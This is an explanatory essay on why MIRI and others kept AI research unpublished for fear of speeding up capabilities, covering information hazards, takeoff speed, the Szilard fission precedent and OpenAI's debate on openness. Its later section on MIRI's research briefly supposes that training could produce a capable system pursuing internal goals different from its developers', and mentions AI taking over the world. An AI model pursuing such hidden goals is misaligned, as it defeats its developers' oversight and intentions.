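# Keeping AI research unpublished by default for fear of speeding up AI capabilities

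## Why an idea about AI might be dangerous to publish

Some organisations that study the risks of AI keep much of their research unpublished because they fear it would help others build dangerous AI systems sooner. The clearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works mainly on mathematical and foundational questions. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a survey of the field, describes MIRI as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI, meaning the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

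MIRI does alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Although MIRI was not trying to advance AI capabilities, alignment research can also produce capability insights, which are ideas that make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. The fear is that such insights will speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, so that it arrives before anyone knows how to align it.

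In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread of true information. In the AI debate, the term usually means, more narrowly, information that helps others build dangerous AI sooner. Bostrom distinguished hazardous data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from hazardous ideas, which create risk even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible. AI research produces many such ideas, so publishing a paper but keeping its source code private may protect very little. Bostrom noted the usual presumption in favour of knowledge, and he catalogued the hazards without judging how they compare with the benefits.

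### Why a fast takeoff raises the stakes

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on a forum where much of this debate took place, defines a "hard" takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months and a "soft" one as lasting years or decades. In Bostrom's scheme, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports it, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. For decisions about publishing, the useful definition of fast takeoff is a change from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months, too quick for society to adjust.

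A formula of Bostrom's helps to explain how so quick a change could come about. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online discussion of his book *Superintelligence*, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply all the effort at first, but the system supplies some itself once it can do AI research. If the effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence *I*, so that it equals *kI*, and recalcitrance stays fixed at *R*, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every (*R*/*k*) × ln 2 units of time. An idea that halves *R* halves the doubling time, and a developer who has the idea pulls further ahead of one who lacks it with every doubling. If recalcitrance rises instead, because the easy improvements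 run out, growth slows and the takeoff may be gradual.

In the fast scenario, a few insights might determine when the critical system appears. If computing power is already plentiful and only one or two ideas are missing, publishing one of them brings that date forward and may change who gets there first. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* compares a world where each developer must make every discovery in-house with one where the winner adds a single final insight to a shared stock of ideas. In-house discovery gives large groups an advantage out of proportion to their size, whereas with a shared stock a group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size, so a small team has a real chance. Being first could matter enormously. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra points out that if a six-month lead in AI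 becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else.

Earlier AGI also means less time for alignment research. The safety margin depends on when AGI arrives and when a method for aligning it arrives. A paper that brings AGI forward by six months and the alignment method forward by a year adds six months to that margin. If the figures were reversed, the paper would reduce the margin by six months, however good its safety content. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom thought that general openness in AI would tend to reduce the margin, because safety researchers would share their work anyway and so would gain less from a push towards openness. That premise fails for an institute that withholds its alignment work. Such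 an institute has to weigh the time it saves by not helping capabilities against the time that outside alignment researchers lose.

Publishing can also make mistakes harder to correct. Bostrom imagines that the last piece of safety engineering takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the AI works. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and sharing algorithms makes races closer. If takeoff lasts only weeks, no team would have time to finish it. Publication is also hard to reverse. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, collected writing on information hazards, including a comment that people can disclose a secret later but can hardly make a disclosed idea secret again.

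Almost all of this weakens under a gradual takeoff. Progress then depends on thousands of papers, along with chips, data and engineering, so one more paper changes the overall pace only slightly. Governments have time to react, and developers can test successive, somewhat stronger systems and fix what goes wrong. Even Bostrom, who took the fast scenarios seriously, expected marginal increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. He gave more weight to their effect on how close the race would be. So the case for withholding a particular idea has to assume that few important ideas are missing and that this is plausibly one of them. The long, cumulative history of AI research is some evidence against that assumption, though it doesn't rule it out for the last steps.

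### Takeoff speed and timelines

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists, though people in this debate often confuse the two. A researcher can expect AGI in five years and a slow takeoff, or AGI in forty years and a fast one. Cotra's essay for Planned Obsolescence isolates takeoff speed by assuming that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology. On the fast view, AI then improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, and needs only months, weeks or days more to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the same transformation takes years, because the loop of AI improving AI also requires automating the physical side of AI production. Many sceptics accept the date but expect no takeoff. Cotra suspects that these different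 expectations about takeoff explain most of the remaining disagreement about risk.

The date of AGI and the speed of takeoff may still be correlated, but it is not settled in which direction. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a later AGI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise supposes that if AI research were fully automated only around 2045, progress afterwards would probably be slower than if this happened earlier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, partly because there are only a handful of leading laboratories now, so they could coordinate more easily.

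MIRI observed that publishing foundational theory is less dangerous if existing deep learning methods are already very close to AGI, because new theory would have little time to influence how anyone builds it. The danger is greater when AGI is far enough off for others to develop the theory into working methods. A trick that directly improves today's systems is different, since it could affect how AGI is built even if AGI is near. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and its leadership did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

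### A rule for deciding what to publish

A simple rule captures most of the trade-off. Publish if

*B* > *p* × *q* × *H*

where *B* is the expected safety benefit of publishing, *p* is the chance that the idea helps capabilities, *q* is the chance that it then reaches people who would use it that way, and *H* is the harm if they do. Both sides need the same unit. A post in Nonlinear's collection uses humanity's chance of survival, subtracting the added risk from bad actors who learn of a danger from the gain through better preparation. With invented figures, let *p* be one in ten, *q* one in two, and *H* a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. The right-hand side is then 0.01 percentage points, and publishing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in ten thousand.

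The benefit *B* depends on whether and how other alignment researchers will use the result, perhaps years later. It also includes corrections from outside readers, and the authors can't know in advance which errors those readers will catch.

MIRI illustrated *p* with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes computation more trustworthy but not faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to spread widely. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise pictures of cats, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An alignment result might resemble either, and researchers may not find out which for five or ten years. In addition, *p* and *B* probably rise together. A deep account of how optimisation works would be just what alignment researchers want, and for the same reason it might interest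 anyone building a stronger optimiser.

The relevant part of *q* is the *extra* chance that publication creates. This depends partly on what Nonlinear's summaries call counterfactual rarity, meaning how many other people already have the idea or soon will. If a rival laboratory would reach it next month, withholding it delays its spread by only a month. Unpublished ideas can also leak. Conjecture, an alignment start-up, calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 74%. With 95% reliability it falls to 21%, and with 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that the 30 people act independently, which colleagues do not, but it shows that *q* is seldom zero even without publication. Bostrom warned that concealment can even add to the risk, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

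Nobody has observed the event that *H* refers to. The size of *H* depends on takeoff speed, who picks up the idea, and how much alignment work remains at that point, all of which are disputed. Two people who agree on every other term could still reach opposite conclusions if one expects a gradual takeoff and the other expects a fast one.

The three estimates on the right-hand side of the rule are multiplied together, so their errors compound. If each might be three times too high or too low, the product might be 27 times too high or too low, a range of more than 700 to one. Estimates of harm are also subject to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several groups hold the same idea and each decides alone, the idea gets published as soon as the most optimistic group judges it safe, and that group is the most likely to have underestimated the harm. Under one approach in Nonlinear's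 collection, a researcher therefore acts on a positive expected value only after adjusting for this effect. The multiplication rule won't often yield a number that people should trust, and is probably most useful for showing two people where they disagree.

### Acceleration, misuse and commercial advantage

AI research is also kept secret for reasons other than the fear of bringing AGI forward, and Bostrom's catalogue lists the main ones separately. Fear of acceleration falls under what he called development hazard, where progress in a field gives people new powers and harm follows even if no particular enemy exists. Fear of misuse is closer to his enemy hazard, where information strengthens someone who means harm, such as a terrorist who learns how to make a pathogen more lethal. A company that hides a training method from competitors faces an intellectual property hazard, because it wants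 to avoid losing its own position.

These motives lead to different behaviour. Someone worried about misuse can share a finding with any reputable laboratory, but someone worried about acceleration has to be most wary of those laboratories, because they have the staff and computers to act on a capability insight quickly. A company protecting its market position keeps an idea to itself so that it can use it, whereas an organisation that fears acceleration has a reason not to build stronger systems with the idea at all. Outsiders cannot tell from an unpublished result which motive is behind it, and a company may hold all three at once. Conjecture tried to prevent this confusion by limiting its own rules to information that would speed up AGI and stating that they did not cover risks to its public image.

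### Who has to make the case

Two organisations could adopt the same inequality and still publish very different amounts, depending on what they do when the answer is unclear. Under case-by-case review with a presumption of openness, they publish a result unless someone gives a reason to withhold it, while under a default of secrecy they withhold it until someone gives a reason to release it. With estimates as loose as those above, a large share of results will be unclear, and many will never get a proper review because review takes time, so the default will determine whether they are published. MIRI required a reason to release results, and described many insights near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless." Conjecture similarly favoured secrecy at the start of a project, since anyone could ask for a new project to be secret and the company's head had to justify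 a refusal.

The argument for withholding by default is that an organisation can later publish a result it wrongly withheld, but cannot undo publishing one it should have withheld. This holds only if someone actually reconsiders the decision to withhold. An essay in Nonlinear's collection argues that the benefits of secrecy are easy to see while its drawbacks build up slowly and unnoticed, so organisations tend to keep secrets long after secrecy stops helping them.

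An organisation can set different publication defaults for different kinds of information. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. It draws on Bostrom's view that openness about strategy is probably beneficial. A laboratory could keep an algorithm secret and still tell outsiders what it is trying to build and when it expects to succeed.

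## The case for withholding AI ideas before 2018

People who wanted to keep AI ideas secret had a precedent in nuclear physics. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in New York, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on nuclear fission, because he feared Nazi Germany would use the results to build a bomb. The researcher Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI. According to *New report* (2015), MIRI's summary of her conclusions, the aim was to check whether Szilard really had foreseen a disruptive technology and reduced its risk, and whether the story held lessons for advanced AI.

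### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Weart pieced the story together in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) from the physicists' letters and later interviews. Szilard began looking in 1933 for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes a nucleus releases more than one new neutron. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Patents usually make inventions more public, so in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how Szilard expected the patent to help. She could not establish whether he meant to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that the patent did neither. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists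 thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

News of the discovery of fission reached New York in January 1939. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the danger was real and act accordingly.

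By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases about two neutrons. German troops had just invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the group's papers. Then Szilard learned that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had published the finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. Szilard also thought Joliot would eventually have to agree to withhold his results too, because Columbia could read them without revealing its own.

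Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris on 31 March that would delay publication but still let scientists get credit for being first. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, and the journals would hold off printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers.

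Joliot refused, partly because he disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, feared that losing priority would cost them the money to develop nuclear power, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. Because of a mistaken press report, they also believed that the Washington group had already announced the main result. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

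The paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's report, the publication caused several powers to start nuclear *weapons* programmes. Weart is more cautious. He describes programmes of research into nuclear energy, and counts the Soviet Union only as a possible case. His caution seems right, since in spring 1939 nobody had discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for a bomb.

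OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, likewise says that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused. It recovered in 1940, after war had broken out. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. When Szilard asked the government's uranium committee for help, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

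Two papers from that spring show how hard it was to tell which results mattered. Louis Turner at Princeton worked out that uranium-238 in a reactor should turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. He had not realised this was the easiest route to a bomb, but he delayed publication at Szilard's request. But in June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step of the same process, because they had not connected their work with fission.

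Other physicists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin responded by organising a review committee. Journal editors agreed to send it papers related to fission before printing them. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, with no government involvement.

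### The withheld graphite measurement

The best candidate for a secret that changed the war is a measurement Fermi and Anderson made in 1940. They found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite might work as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the figure, but kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists then concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Weart thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

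Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give reasons to doubt this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured how readily nuclei in the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity captured neutrons. He got 9.2 millibarns and attributed 7.5 of them to the carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Using modern data, Park and colleagues put the German graphite at about 7.7 and pure carbon at only 3.15. Traces of boron account for most of the difference.

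Bothe missed the boron, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected it within months. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, because purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and steelmakers needed the coke Germany had. American graphite was barely pure enough until the Americans found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

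Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the hidden number, 3.0 millibarns, on theoretical grounds in 1939. Fermi and Anderson later obtained the same value, probably with the help of an experimental error. If the Americans had published it, German physicists might have looked for boron sooner, but they would still have lacked purer coke. Park and colleagues wrote about Germany's decision, not American secrecy, but their findings make Weart's suggestion much less plausible.

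Secrecy also kept the figure from people who could have used it against Germany. The French reactor physicists who escaped to England favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The episode is weak evidence that secrecy changed the outcome. It is good evidence that scientists can keep a field's results private without a government order, at least for a while and in wartime, and that one group with the same result can defeat the attempt by publishing it.

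The physicists also had advantages that AI researchers lack. Only a few laboratories could do the key neutron experiments, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, the *Physical Review*. AI researchers post papers on public servers without asking an editor. The physicists feared a specific thing, a chain reaction, and could test for it. Nobody can give a comparable description of the ideas still missing for AGI. If Turner, McMillan and Abelson could misjudge their own papers with these advantages, AI researchers will probably do worse. That supports caution, but it also means a cautious group could hide many harmless results and still release the dangerous one.

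The aims differed too. Szilard wanted to keep results from an enemy while colleagues on his own side kept using them, and the American project used them to build a bomb. People who fear speeding up AI worry about what well-funded laboratories in their own country will do, and many of the colleagues they would otherwise share results with work at those laboratories.

### Attention hazards and the unilateralist's curse

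Bostrom's typology of information hazards supplied terms for this debate. He sorted the hazards by how the information travels and by what it does. Besides hazardous data and hazardous ideas, he described attention hazards, where drawing attention to a powerful idea increases the risk even though the idea is already known. Joliot's April paper was partly a hazard of this kind. Physicists everywhere had already heard of fission, but the paper convinced several of them that they should write to their governments about it. Bostrom also included artificial intelligence hazards, where the threat comes mainly from a program's cognitive abilities rather than the equipment it controls at the start.

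The typology gives no guidance for cases where several groups hold the same hazardous idea. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that the most optimistic group in effect decides for all, even when every group wants what is best for everyone. Armstrong (2016) compared this in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everybody else valued the item less.

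A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that publishing an idea would do net harm, that five laboratories have the idea, and that each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten laboratories, the chance of publishing by mistake rises to 65%. If the five laboratories had instead decided by majority vote, they would have published by mistake less than 1% of the time. One laboratory can achieve little alone. If one of the five resolves never to publish, the chance of publication falls only from 41% to 34%.

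It is generous to assume that laboratories err independently, since those that read the same literature will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance would stay at 10% regardless of the number of laboratories, and voting would not help.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which an agent gives weight to what the others think before acting alone. The principle does not itself favour secrecy. If each of the five laboratories could veto publication and had a 10% chance of misjudging a *beneficial* idea as harmful, they would wrongly suppress it 41% of the time. The bias is towards publication only because one party can publish without the others' agreement, as Joliot did in 1939.

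*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique of the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, disputes that acting alone is usually harmful. It also notes their admission that historical experience does not clearly vindicate their principle of conformity. Szilard is an awkward case for that principle. In 1935 almost every physicist he approached thought he was wrong, and if he had deferred to them he would have dropped the subject. Conformity works best when everyone has roughly the same information and their judgments differ mainly by chance, so it works badly when one person has thought about a problem for years and the rest have not.

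### MIRI's hope of a lasting lead

Another argument for secrecy is that it could give projects aimed at safe AI a long-term advantage over projects aimed simply at AGI, even if no single result is dangerous. It came up in a 2013 online discussion of one of MIRI's technical problems, after a reader supposed that MIRI considered a lot of its work too dangerous to describe. The person who replied was apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, since another participant answered him with a remark about the hero of Yudkowsky's fiction. He denied that MIRI was withholding a lot and said that, as far as he knew, no existing knowledge was imminently dangerous. The purpose of not sharing was to build up an advantage for "friendly AI" projects, as safe AI projects were then called. That advantage cannot build up if researchers share every line of work until it becomes dangerous.

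This argument is close to Szilard's point that Columbia could read Joliot's papers while Joliot could not read Columbia's. It also commits its supporters to more than the fear of acceleration does, because a lead is useful only if the people who hold it eventually build something with it or pass it to someone who will.

A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that the plan could work when people and information move so freely. The sceptic argued that a group can hide a small trade secret, but not a large body of knowledge that it still has to develop.

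A simple model in Bostrom's paper on openness points to a further difficulty. Suppose that building AGI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

and a team of *n* researchers has found it with probability

*q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*)

The team's chance of having all *k* ideas is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times the loner's. If *ry* is 0.1 and the team has ten members, the team is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed when one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely when three are. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but the direction of the effect is plausible. If every laboratory kept its ideas to itself, large companies would be far ahead of a small nonprofit. The nonprofit could build a lead through secrecy only while the large laboratories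 kept publishing.

MIRI was much more open in these years than the argument might suggest. In another reply in the 2013 discussion, someone writing on MIRI's behalf said that danger was almost never the reason a result went undescribed. Writing results up was hard, and MIRI was not sure it had anyone suitable to hire for the job. At the end of 2014 MIRI published a technical research agenda, and papers on its problems followed. The best known, from 2016, introduced logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI also put Grace's study of Szilard online, along with two of her interviews.

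### OpenAI and the arguments for openness

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In an interview quoted by Bostrom, Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could hold overwhelming power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reports much discussion over the previous year about how open AI research should be, including OpenAI's announcement. She notes that many had good reason to fear letting a few people decide the values of AGI. The pieces she lists include *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

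Alexander's answer depended on takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, there may never be a time when many people have comparable systems and keep one another in check. Safety work takes time, so sharing research helps whichever project skips the safety work. In a slow takeoff, Musk's argument is much stronger.

The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. In a January 2016 email to Musk and others, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever summarised its argument about the danger of a hard takeoff and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He still favoured sharing everything for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. The email became public only in March 2024, when OpenAI released it during a legal dispute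 with Musk. It shows that safety was among the reasons the founders gave one another for future secrecy, but not how much weight safety would have once OpenAI also had products to protect.

Bostrom's paper, which was circulating by August 2016, gives the fullest account from this period of the arguments on both sides. He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, because algorithms cost little to copy and more people could use them. Faster progress towards advanced AI also has arguments in its favour. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so somebody who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to want the benefits of superintelligence soon. Superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. For somebody who gives future generations equal weight, the overall chance of an existential catastrophe matters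 more than when superintelligence arrives.

Bostrom's argument most relevant to MIRI concerns self-deception. Developers get much more objective feedback about a system's capabilities than about its safety, so optimism can more easily distort their beliefs about safety. Outside critics should therefore help safety work more than capabilities work. Outsiders may also be more willing than a company's own staff to work on safety, because its benefits go to everyone. Bostrom allowed that this could reverse for an unusually altruistic group, because outsiders would dilute its focus on safety. But he added that most groups will think they are unusually altruistic whether or not they are, which makes the exception easy to abuse.

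He judged openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. That condition is hard to meet for an institute whose safety research consists of basic theory about intelligence and optimisation, because publishing such theory could also help others build more capable AI.

Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later. If advanced AI is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes now will have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness does little to make the race closer at the end. But he pointed out that a laboratory that can stop sharing at any time has not credibly committed to sharing AI's benefits, and that commitment was one of the main attractions of openness. He also noted that if closed projects can open up more easily than open ones can close, starting closed leaves more options.

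OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 made public its plan to publish less AI research. OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, and the sharing of safety, policy and standards research to become more important. MIRI went further that November, when it decided to keep even its alignment results internal by default.

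## MIRI's 2018 decision and its reasons

MIRI announced its new policy on 22 November 2018 in a post under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares. Soares (2018) said that several colleagues had written parts of the post and that he endorsed all of it. He wanted to explain his thinking about the decision, and did not claim that his reasons would lead every rational person in his position to the same strategy.

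MIRI had begun keeping some of its research private before the 2018 announcement. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the institute's senior staff now thought AGI might come sooner than they had previously expected. It also said that MIRI planned to explore some new research directions without publishing anything about them until at least late 2017. The staff did not know how far this work might overlap with capabilities research, and publishing it might bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time for alignment. Working privately would also spare researchers from thinking through the risks of each new result. MIRI meant to review the programme in autumn 2017. By late 2018, it had made nonpublication the default for most of its research.

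### The research begun in 2017

Most of what outsiders know about the withheld research comes from a few paragraphs in Soares's post. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky, and Benya Fallenstein, and Fallenstein had started a forerunner of the project about three years earlier.

The most ambitious aim was a new foundation for optimisation, the process of searching for something that scores well on some measure. Modern machine learning mostly does this by gradient descent. A neural network contains a long list of adjustable numbers, *θ*, and makes errors whose total size is *L*. A computer works out how a small change in each number would affect the error, and then changes them all slightly in the direction that reduces it:

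*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here ∇*L*(*θ*) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. After very many steps the network may perform extremely well, but nobody learns from the procedure how it does so. MIRI was looking for methods that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but which researchers could understand and direct from the start. It was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or ease of use. Soares conceded that many ways of looking for such methods were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but he thought MIRI's had a chance.

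MIRI also wanted to find parts of cognition that could be transparent, so that someone inspecting a system could follow its thinking. Early AI programs were fairly easy to read because programmers wrote their symbols and rules by hand, but the programs coped badly with situations the rules did not cover. MIRI did not want to return to hand-written rules or to ignore processing below the level of explicit symbols. The remaining theme was experimental work, for which MIRI was building software to study alignment problems it considered deeper than any that researchers had tried to study this way before.

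The researchers wrote much of this software in Haskell, a programming language that labels each piece of data and each function with a type. The compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects code whose types do not fit together. The team often used type theory, the mathematics behind these labels, to think about its code. Soares told prospective recruits that they would be able to tell clearly whether they were making progress, by whether the compiler accepted their code and whether they had a proof. He hoped the work might help answer, among other questions, whether there is any loophole-free way to limit how much optimisation goes on inside an optimiser.

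This approach changed whom MIRI could employ. Its older research needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but strong engineers could contribute to the new work. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) set a goal of adding about ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers, and warned that most of their experiments would fail. MIRI (2018) reported in a fundraising appeal the following November that it had added two. It then announced that it had recruited Edward Kmett, whom its December newsletter described as a prominent Haskell developer who maintained many of the libraries around the language's core libraries (MIRI 2018).

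None of this would let an outsider judge whether the research was working. Early in 2018 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant predicted the year's progress in each research area on a scale from one to five, but MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) left out any work the institute did not expect to make public soon. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had largely failed, but Soares's account of it there adds little technical detail.

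Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, which drew a dozen comments. Readers could only guess at what the research involved. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. He argued that any model that can classify pictures of cats will be complicated, and he doubted that a different class of model could prevent this. The best he could suggest was a model made of reusable parts, each small enough for a person to think about, with few connections between them.

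MIRI kept publishing other work. Its older programme, Agent Foundations, studies how systems reason and make decisions when they are part of the world they reason about. Garrabrant and Abram Demski completed *Embedded Agency*, a long public introduction to this research, in the same weeks as the announcement, according to MIRI's November newsletter (MIRI, 2018).

### Why MIRI wanted deconfusion quickly

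The old and new programmes shared a goal that MIRI calls deconfusion. Soares defined it as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, a child who hears that eight plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and seem to prove that eight is zero. Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused. Students today can avoid the mistake because Georg Cantor and others developed coherent, teachable concepts.

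Logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was progress of this kind. Soares wrote that a few years earlier, MIRI could not write down any theory of how to do this sensibly, even in principle. He valued the paper more for reducing confusion than for any particular theorem, and agreed that machine learning researchers had no practical use for the method.

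MIRI thought this work was urgent because people might build AGI without understanding it. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding or designing it. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people pursue other goals and use birth control. Soares feared that a great deal of gradient descent might likewise produce a capable system whose internal goals differed from those its developers had trained it to pursue. To prevent this, researchers would need precise concepts of what optimisation is and what it means to aim a system at a task, and he thought existing concepts were too imprecise.

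He illustrated the problem with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Intuitively, nobody needs to worry about AlphaGo taking over the world, partly because it reasons only about Go. But it is hard to say how reasoning about a board differs from reasoning about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who falsely believes that spirits fill the forest still seems to be reasoning about the real world.

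Soares also expected the work to be serial, meaning that some insights would become possible only after others had matured. If a problem needs five such steps and each takes at least three years, it will take at least 15 years however many people work on it, so a late start is hard to make up. This is a reason to start early, but it gives little reason for or against publishing. If outsiders could complete even one step faster, sharing the earlier steps with them would shorten the whole sequence.

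An early reply showed how outsiders could help. John Maxwell, another LessWrong commenter, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" in two senses. He thought the mathematical task of finding the highest or lowest value of a function had little in common with what an agent does when it changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. Soares had admitted that he could not explain the word without taking care to avoid nonsense, so Maxwell was criticising the kind of concept that MIRI was trying to clarify.

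### The rule and its five reasons

Under the new rule, most results found at MIRI would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Soares added that such a decision would usually depend on a specific safety benefit MIRI expected from the release. He did not say who would decide, or when MIRI would reconsider results it had withheld.

The scope of the rule was also a little unclear. The fundraising appeal that month described it as a policy for the new research directions, whereas Soares said it covered most of MIRI's research. His broader description fits what happened, since MIRI wrote in 2020 that most of its work outside those directions was also nondisclosed by default.

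Soares summarised the case in five reasons. One was that MIRI wanted to reduce existential risk quickly. A group in a hurry may want all the help it can get, so this reason supports secrecy only if the group also believes that sharing takes more time than it saves.

Soares held that belief partly because he thought half-formed ideas were little use to others. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the research, and few seemed to gain much from it. He compared MIRI's current work to the notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena but could record his intuitions only in hundreds of pages of observations and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could safely skip Faraday's notes and wait for Maxwell's equations.

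The example also supports sharing early. Maxwell did not work in Faraday's laboratory and, as Soares says, found the equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his results private until he could express them in mathematics, Maxwell would have had much less to start from. Most readers may gain nothing from an unfinished idea, but sharing it can be worthwhile if one reader does, and the author may not know who that will be.

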